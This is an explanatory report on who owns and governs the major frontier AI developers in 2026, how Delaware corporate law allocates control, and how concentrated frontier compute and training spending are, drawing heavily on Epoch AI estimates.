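# Major frontier AI developers in 2026: who owns them, who governs them and how concentrated frontier training is

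## Frontier training and the ways a company is controlled

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few companies do this. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, covers five of the largest: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Chinese developers are some months behind.

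The shareholders of these companies are fairly easy to identify, but it is harder to find out who can decide what the companies do, because a founder, a nonprofit, a trust, a supplier or a government may hold a power that a list of shareholders does not show. The most important decisions are releasing a model, pausing training, replacing the chief executive and selling the company.

### Training runs and compute

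A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the developer's computers repeatedly have the model guess the next word in a text, compare the guess with the real word, and adjust the weights so that the guess would have been slightly better. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A training run is one pass through this process on many chips working together. The Russian-language site InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips) for GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate data center in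 Texas.

"Frontier model" has no agreed definition. For a study of how long training runs last, Epoch AI counted a language model as frontier if it ranked among the five largest by training compute when it came out. (Compute is the computing capacity used to research, train and run models.) That rule is easy to apply, but capability is a better test, though a less precise one, because a model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training.

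The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run Epoch knew of as of mid-2026 was the one behind Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but developers seldom publish the figure, so other runs may have been larger.

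To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At 35 percent utilization, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips, which peak at about 989 trillion operations a second, needs about 400 million chip-hours. That is 100,000 chips running for five and a half months. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $800 million. At 15 percent utilization, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, it costs almost $1.9 billion. The number of chips alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of a run.

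All of this concerns the final training run, which produces the model released to the public. Most research spending goes to earlier work, such as testing ideas at smaller scale, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of it. They made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

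These numbers are rough. MiniMax's share is higher in large part because of its Hailuo video models, and it drops to about 12 percent when their training is excluded. The shares also measure dollars, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs would have a somewhat larger share if measured in operations. Still, three companies of very different sizes show the same pattern. A "pause in training" that covered only final runs would have left about nine-tenths of OpenAI's 2024 research compute budget untouched.

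The term "training compute" also covers much more than final training runs. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending under that heading at $3 billion, which is about six times what the final runs cost.

The remaining use of compute is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Epoch AI estimates that inference took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and research and training took the other half. Because the same chips can often do either job, analysts usually measure a developer's total capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single H100 chip. With a million of them, a lab could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's flagship model in 2023) at the same time.

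OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing hardware they depend on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google and Meta own enormous amounts of hardware, and their managers decide how much of it their AI labs can use.

### How a corporation makes decisions

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware's rules are also a fair guide to the others, because every American state has an equivalent of the central provision, according to Open Casebook's teaching materials on corporate law.

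The chain of control starts with shareholders, who meet each year to elect directors under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it. Each share carries one vote unless the charter, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. The candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, unless the company has adopted a stricter rule.

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board runs the company or oversees those who do. Shareholders cannot order the chief executive to release a model or hold one back. The board hires and fires executives, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. If most shareholders want a new chief executive and the board does not, they have to replace the board. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove directors at any time without giving a reason, but they generally need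 cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Some large transactions, including mergers, require a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for themselves. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing and requires good faith. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and Delaware courts intervene only when directors have been grossly negligent. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest, took due care and acted in good faith.

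Directors of an ordinary company have some room for caution. Their duty is essentially to maximize profits, according to jeanne-s (2026), a blogger who has written a guide to the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, but in practice it is looser. If a board held back a model for six months because it feared lawsuits, or the damage an accident would do to the business, it would be making the kind of judgment that courts leave alone. Its legal position would be weaker if it said openly that it was sacrificing the stockholders for the sake of strangers. Directors of a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen, must also weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of other people.

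### Five things that pass for ownership

"Owning" part of an AI developer can mean any of five things. The same people often have all five in a small firm, but different parties usually hold them at the companies that train frontier models.

Shares can carry economic rights, which are a claim on the company's profits and on the money from a sale, and voting rights, which are a say in the matters that shareholders decide. A company can separate the two by creating classes of shares with different rights. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, a class may have full, limited or no voting power. The judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023) described the common dual-class company, in which two classes earn the same money per share but carry different votes. If the company also issues nonvoting stock, the judge observed,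 insiders can stay in control however small their economic stake becomes.

The right to appoint directors is narrower than a general vote but often more valuable. Under Section 141 of the Delaware code, a company's charter can give holders of a particular class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld such a class at Giant Food, a grocery company that two families controlled equally. To prevent deadlock, the company had created stock with the power to elect a director but no right to dividends. Anthropic has gone further, with a single share, held by a trust, that elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

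A contractual veto is a right to block a decision under an agreement, so its holder need not own any shares. Lenders and large investors commonly ask for one. The law limits how far a company may sign away its board's authority. In a published opinion, a Delaware judge held that a founder's right to approve a long list of major transactions in advance violated section 141 of the Delaware Code, although he accepted that versions of the same term could well be valid in a commercial contract. Delaware's legislature later changed the statute to allow such agreements with shareholders. Another section of the code gives holders of a share class their own vote on charter amendments that would damage the rights of that class, even without a contract.

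A supplier can have leverage without a veto. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*.

The chief executive and other executives manage the company day to day. They decide which experiments get chips, when a final training run starts and, unless the board intervenes, when a model goes on sale. Formally, the board can dismiss them at will. OpenAI's board had full legal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and did so in November 2023, but it reinstated him within days under pressure from investors and employees.

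An invented company, Larkspur, shows how widely the five can diverge. Of its 1,000 shares, 950 are Class A, spread among pension funds and other investors, and 50 are Class B, all owned by Ms. Ode. Every share earns the same dividend and has one vote on mergers and similar questions. But under the charter, only Class B shares carry votes in the election of the company's five directors.

If Larkspur pays out $100 million, the investors receive $95 million and Ode receives $5 million, but Ode picks the whole board. The investors cannot remove her directors without cause, because only the class that elected them can do that. They also cannot easily take away Class B's right to elect the board, since the amendment would need Ode's vote. Larkspur's chief executive, who owns no shares, decides what to train and when to release it. If Ode wants him to pause a training run and he refuses, she has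 no right to order him to do it. She has to persuade the directors, or replace them with people who will dismiss him. Even the directors she appoints owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders, and they may refuse her before she removes them.

A merger that sells Larkspur needs the board's approval and then a majority of the 1,000 votes, so the investors can block a merger that Ode favors but can't start one against her board's wishes. Suppose a cloud company has also lent Larkspur money under a contract that forbids any sale without the lender's consent. The lender can then stop a sale that everyone else supports, even though it has no shares and no seat on the board.

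Ode could instead have secured her position with extra votes per share. If each of her 50 shares carried more than 19 votes, she would outvote the other 950 shares and win every election of directors and every merger vote. At 20 votes each, for example, she would have 1,000 votes against 950. Extra votes give a founder more power than the right to appoint the board does, and one company can use both arrangements. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They jointly cast 50.1 percent of the general vote, while the trust elects most of the board.

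### The main developers in December 2026

The companies release new models every few months. OpenAI's latest are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it compares with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Meta followed Muse Spark 1.3 (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026) with Muse Spark Open, whose weights anyone can download (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores highest among downloadable models on a cybersecurity index in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, at a level the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier.

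AI companies' names and legal forms change quickly. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and called it SpaceXAI, and Musk has since renamed it again, according to Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's "super intelligence" demand*.

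Among frontier AI companies with no other large business, Anthropic was the first to go public. Khaleej Times called it the first frontier AI company to do so, but SpaceX had listed in June (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026), and shares in Google's parent and in Meta have traded for many years. OpenAI remains private and is reportedly considering a listing in 2027.

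| Developer | Model family | Parent | Legal form | Listed on a stock exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors | Public benefit corporation | No |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | Google, itself part of Alphabet | Part of an ordinary for-profit company | Yes, through Alphabet |
| Anthropic | Claude | None | Public benefit corporation | Yes, on Nasdaq since November 2026 |
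| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse Spark | Meta | Part of an ordinary for-profit company | Yes, through Meta |
| SpaceXAI (SpaceX Super Intelligence since October 2026) | Grok | SpaceX | Part of an ordinary for-profit company | Yes, through SpaceX since June 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM | None | Ordinary for-profit company | Yes, in Hong Kong since January 2026 |

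## How much of frontier training a few developers account for

No developer publishes how much compute it uses for frontier training, so outsiders have to start from the total compute each company has available for research, training and serving users. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated this total for five American developers as of December 2025. Epoch believes these five had more compute than any other AI developer, but it also explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that it began with American companies because it knows them best.

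| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (median, in H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosures of electric power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share of them |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electric power |
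| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share of them |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's filings and satellite images |

Epoch gets each median from a simulation that draws many possible values for every uncertain input and calculates a total for each draw. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those totals. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

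### From electric power to chips

The OpenAI figure is the best founded because OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this capacity into chips. A server with Nvidia H100s needs about 1,450 watts per chip, including networking and other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. Because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. The result is about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million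 in all.

Epoch also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the prices of the time would have rented about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from spending is 506,000 and the estimate from power is 384,000.

Anthropic's figure relies on an estimate by its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts. According to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, OpenAI compared the two companies to argue that its own lead was growing, so it had a reason to choose a low number. Epoch gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also assumes that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that delivers less computing per watt than Blackwell.

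Some independent evidence supports the memo. Epoch estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere. Spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent of OpenAI's bill, although it supposedly had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic's prospectus later gave a figure of $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which raises the ratio only to 45 percent. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its chips may have been cheaper.

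Epoch's estimate for SpaceXAI is close to a direct count of chips. SpaceX's filings and public statements describe the Colossus data centers near Memphis, which held about 554,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch adds a small allowance for rented capacity. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether part of an extension was already running on December 31. The methodology page gives a median of 635,000, compared with 615,000 in the September announcement.

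Google and Meta are the hardest cases, even though their chip purchases are fairly well known, because neither company discloses how much of its hardware its AI lab can use. For Google the calculation runs as follows:

5.0 million H100-equivalents owned × 69% installed and running × 46% used for DeepMind ≈ 1.6 million

The first two numbers come from chip sales and typical installation times. Epoch AI acknowledges that the third is largely guesswork. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models and research use 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, for an average of 46 percent. Its range for the combined share is 32 to 67 percent. DeepMind would have had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the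 low end, slightly fewer than Anthropic, and 2.3 million at the high end, clearly more than OpenAI.

The AI lab's share of Meta's computing power is similarly hard to estimate. Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running, but many of them were used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch attributes about half of the total to the AI lab, with a range of 33 to 81 percent that it calls "vibe-sy," and adds about 90,000 H100-equivalents for chips that Meta may have been renting.

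Epoch's totals for OpenAI and Anthropic aren't fully comparable either. Cloud companies sell access to both developers' models. Epoch counts the chips that run Claude on those services, because Anthropic pays for them, but leaves out the chips Microsoft used for OpenAI's models. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

### Share of world compute

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI compute mainly from chip companies' sales, as its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes. The calculation below, which is not Epoch's own, divides the sum of the five September medians, about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, by each of three possible world totals from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

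| World total, end of 2025 | What it counts | Share of the five | Share of OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Every AI chip sold so far, including chips still in storage or being installed | 31% | 15% |
| 16 million | Chips in operation, if installation takes three months | 38% | 18% |
| 12 million | Chips in operation, if installation takes six months | 51% | 24% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison. The medians for Google and Meta already assume an installation delay of about three months, so dividing by 20 million compares working chips with a total that includes idle ones and makes the share too low. The 51 percent is too high because a six-month delay everywhere would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips, and the five companies' share would then be about 47 percent.

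So others probably had more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch has not broken down this share, but it thinks smaller language-model developers, people running downloadable models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations account for much of it.

### A concentration index, and where to draw the line

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Epoch does not publish one for AI compute, but its medians are enough to work one out. Among the five developers alone, the shares are 28.4, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 percent:

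28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,220

The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. Compute among the five would therefore be highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines but only moderately concentrated under the 2010 ones.

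But the result comes mostly from counting only five companies. Five companies of equal size would score 2,000, the lowest possible score for five, so any group of five exceeds the 1,800 threshold. If the market is instead all 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, the same five contribute only about 325 points. The rest of the index depends on who uses the other 62 percent, but the total stays below 1,000 if no other user is larger than OpenAI.

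Neither boundary fits frontier training exactly, because the narrow one leaves out Chinese developers and the wide one includes chips used for other work, such as ranking Instagram videos. An antitrust agency would have to define the market before measuring concentration, and it would more often measure sales than chips.

### How much of the compute goes to training

Even an accurate count of each developer's chips would not show how much compute goes to frontier training. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference. The rest, roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, went to research and training, mostly experiments. If final training runs took about a tenth of that compute, as in 2024, only about 5 percent of OpenAI's total went to training the models it released.

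Anthropic devotes more of its compute to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) worked out the split from the company's prospectus. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure:

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% at most |
| Free access to Claude | $0.64 billion at most (estimate) | 7% at most |
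| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion at least (estimate) | 66% at least |

A year earlier, customers had accounted for up to 44 percent. The last row still overstates training, because it includes Anthropic employees' use of Claude, which is inference. Anthropic treats its chips as one pool for all purposes and does not disclose how it divides them. Customer demand exceeds what it can serve, so the small share for customers is partly a choice to keep chips for research.

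The developers would look more alike if only compute for research and training were counted. More than half of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went to research, which suggests it used at least 600,000 H100-equivalents for this purpose, compared with OpenAI's 900,000. DeepMind may have used the most. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of expenses in 2025 under a heading that consists mostly of shared AI research. That is less than OpenAI's $19 billion for all research and development, but Google's own chips cost it far less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's. From this, Epoch AI infers, with little confidence, that DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for research.

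Nobody has published each developer's share of final training runs. The five do not have all the hardware for such runs. Nearly ten million H100-equivalents were operating outside the five at the end of 2025. That is enough for almost a hundred simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4's, at 100,000 chips each, if someone could gather the chips in suitable data centers and take them off their current work. A newcomer would also need compute for the experiments that precede a final run.

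### Concentration by output

Another way to count frontier developers is by the capabilities of their models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. According to Epoch AI (2025), that scale can cover both the latest models and models trained with 100,000 times less compute.

The frontier is narrower by this measure than by compute. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in its November newsletter, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equals about four months of progress.

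The number of developers "near" the top depends on how many months behind counts as near. Two developers share the lead, and a seven-month window would add at least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, on cybersecurity tests. The index doesn't include market shares, but if Anthropic and OpenAI alone made up the frontier, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 5,000.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter of 2026, reaches a similar count by different reasoning. It argues that only five companies have been able to spend the billions that a leading model costs, and that three of them have little to show for the money. It criticizes Meta most strongly, saying that the company has never produced a leading general-purpose model. In May, Epoch AI judged Google more favorably, placing DeepMind behind the top two in coding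 by AI agents but still competitive. Both judgments predate the models that the companies released in the autumn, so they are weak evidence about who was third in December.

Developers with more compute do not always get better results. By median estimates, Meta's lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025 and DeepMind had more, yet Anthropic's model now shares first place. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the models of November 2026 were trained on the chips developers had in 2026, and Anthropic has added a great many since the estimates. Benchmarks can also miss models that developers hold back. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected partners.

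### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers, last updated on September 9, end in December 2025. Most newer evidence comes from spending. Epoch calculated on November 18 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost five times as much as a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That is a pace of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic is therefore catching up, though by how much is uncertain. It spent less than half as much as OpenAI in 2025, and its pace in the third quarter of 2026 was four-fifths of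 OpenAI's planned average for the year, but OpenAI was presumably also spending faster by then than in January. Anthropic also secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term deals, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, so its total spending overstates how many chips it got.

Forecasts of electric power leave it unclear whether OpenAI will have more than Anthropic. In its memo, OpenAI predicted that it would have somewhat more than 10 gigawatts in 2027 and Anthropic 7 to 8. Outside forecasts that Epoch cited in May gave each company 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Contracts suggest a much bigger lead for OpenAI. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from the investor publication Air Street Press, counted 26 gigawatts for OpenAI and 6 for Anthropic in deals that disclose their power. This count understates Anthropic's contracted power because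 its agreements with Amazon and Google only partly state gigawatts. Contracted data centers may also take years to start operating.

Anthropic rents some of its new capacity from SpaceX, another of the five. SpaceX's Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026, but it had rented all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Google was due to begin renting a similar amount from SpaceX in October. Such deals shift compute among the five without changing their combined share.

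World compute grew more slowly than either leader's spending. According to Epoch figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the total peak speed of AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because that work also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which are much better in the newest Nvidia systems. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak speed but 73 percent of its capacity to run agents. A developer with many Blackwell chips can therefore serve more users than its H100-equivalents would suggest.

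If the leaders keep growing faster than the total, their share has to rise. In May Epoch AI illustrated how quickly this could happen. It supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of world compute and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

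It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. Epoch called the illustration naïve, and small changes to the growth rates alter it a great deal. Keeping everything else the same and changing only the growth of the world total gives the following results, of which only the middle row is Epoch's scenario:

| Yearly growth of world compute | Top two reach 40% after | Top two reach 80% after |
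|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold, as in the year to mid-2026 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3-fold, as Epoch assumed | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 3.5-fold | 5.2 years | 10.4 years |

Growth in the total appears to be speeding up. Epoch based its assumption on the largest cloud and data-center companies' investment, which had been growing by about 70 percent a year. In the third quarter of 2026, five of them invested $230 billion, 118 percent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the same quarter, twice as many as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

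The earlier *Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project AI 2027, also projected that compute would concentrate, but more slowly. It projected that world compute would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 to the end of 2027, and that the leading AI companies would use a rising share of it.

The leaders' growth would have to slow before they held all the world's compute. Much of the rest is tied up in long contracts, so they would need to buy out other users or wait for new chips. Once they held most of the supply, they could grow no faster than chip production. Epoch estimates that to keep quadrupling from there, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

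## Training costs and the power of cloud suppliers and investors

Training a frontier model costs around a billion dollars, and the research that precedes it costs several times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic raised the money from outside investors and rent nearly all their chips, in several cases from their own investors. Those investors may therefore have more influence over the two developers than their shares alone would give them.

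### What a frontier model costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. These figures include only the part of the hardware's value used up during each run. At rental prices, a run the size of Grok 4's, from 2025, already costs between $800 million and $1.9 billion.

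Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold, so each dollar buys about 40 percent more computing than it did a year earlier. A chart that the writer Poleg built from Epoch's data suggests that costs are growing more slowly. In it, the cost of the most expensive run rises about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly doubles each year. That estimate may be too low, because the data cover only some models and developers seldom publish what a run cost.

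If final training runs use a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a company that spends $1 billion a year on those runs needs about $10 billion a year for all its research compute.

Developers behind the frontier may need to spend much less on training. Denain and Wu explain that they can skip many experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. They can also train on the output of the leaders' models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. In the years that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, or 3 and 4 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion. If followers skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their budgets than of the leaders' budgets. The share was larger at MiniMax but barely larger at Z.ai, so the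 evidence that followers skip experiments is weak. Imitation helps a company stay within a few months of the leaders but does little to help it overtake them.

Hardware is the largest expense. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The leading developers have raised enough to rent data centers on this scale. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion by the end of June, including $65 billion from a single round in May, according to thezvi's report on its prospectus. Even Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

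Developers can also get others to borrow for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help. Anthropic promised to lease the machines for five years. Based on that promise, a company set up for the purpose arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy the machines and repay the lenders from Anthropic's rent. Broadcom agreed to absorb most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because holders of the unprotected debt are also repaid last. A similar arrangement, with Google backing the rent payments, raised $15.2 billion for five data centers.

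Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced this buildout, so Epoch concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic, which already had a leading model and a rapidly growing business. A newcomer would need a company like Broadcom or Google to guarantee its debts, or would have to pay considerably more.

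### Who has tried to enter

Well-known founders can raise billions of dollars, but developing a frontier model can require more. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the American startup Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for another American startup, Thinking Machines Lab, a few months later. At $2 per chip-hour, $3 billion would rent 100,000 H100s for about 20 months. That would cover between one and three runs the size of Grok 4's, depending on how efficiently the chips worked. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, even one such run would require at least $8 billion of research compute. Thinking Machines' first product, released in October 2025, let customers adapt open models that other companies had trained.

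Amazon and Microsoft have plenty of money and chips, and both develop their own models, but neither is among the five developers with the most compute. Amazon introduced its Nova models in December 2024. Microsoft previewed its own large language model, MAI-1, in August 2025 and trained it on about 15,000 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of the time. Microsoft had reason to hold back because its agreement with OpenAI restricted its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work) until October 2025. Both companies could also earn money from their chips immediately by renting them to OpenAI, Anthropic and other customers. Besides chips, a company needs experienced researchers and managers who will reserve the chips for them.

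A new company can overcome this barrier. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by 2025 it had carried out the largest training run that Epoch knows of. But xAI had a very rich founder and built its own data centers unusually quickly.

### Who owns the chips

Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest hyperscalers (owners of clouds and data centers), owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 18 percent of the chips in operation but owned almost none of them. These figures overlap because a chip that Amazon rents to Anthropic counts toward both Amazon's share of ownership and Anthropic's share of use.

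Anthropic and OpenAI's freedom to use rented chips depends on the type of contract. Epoch AI notes that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to a developer's models through its cloud, the developer may be unable to move the chips running those models to research.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

The table compares Anthropic's commitments in two versions of its prospectus, a confidential September draft and the public October version. The September commitments come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which reported on the draft seen by Reuters, and the October commitments come from Tom's Hardware.

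| Supplier | September draft, $ billion | October prospectus, $ billion | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | 161.2 | 161.2 | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least 111.1 | at least 114.5 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | at least 110 | at least 110 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
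| Microsoft | 31.4 | at least 44.9 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
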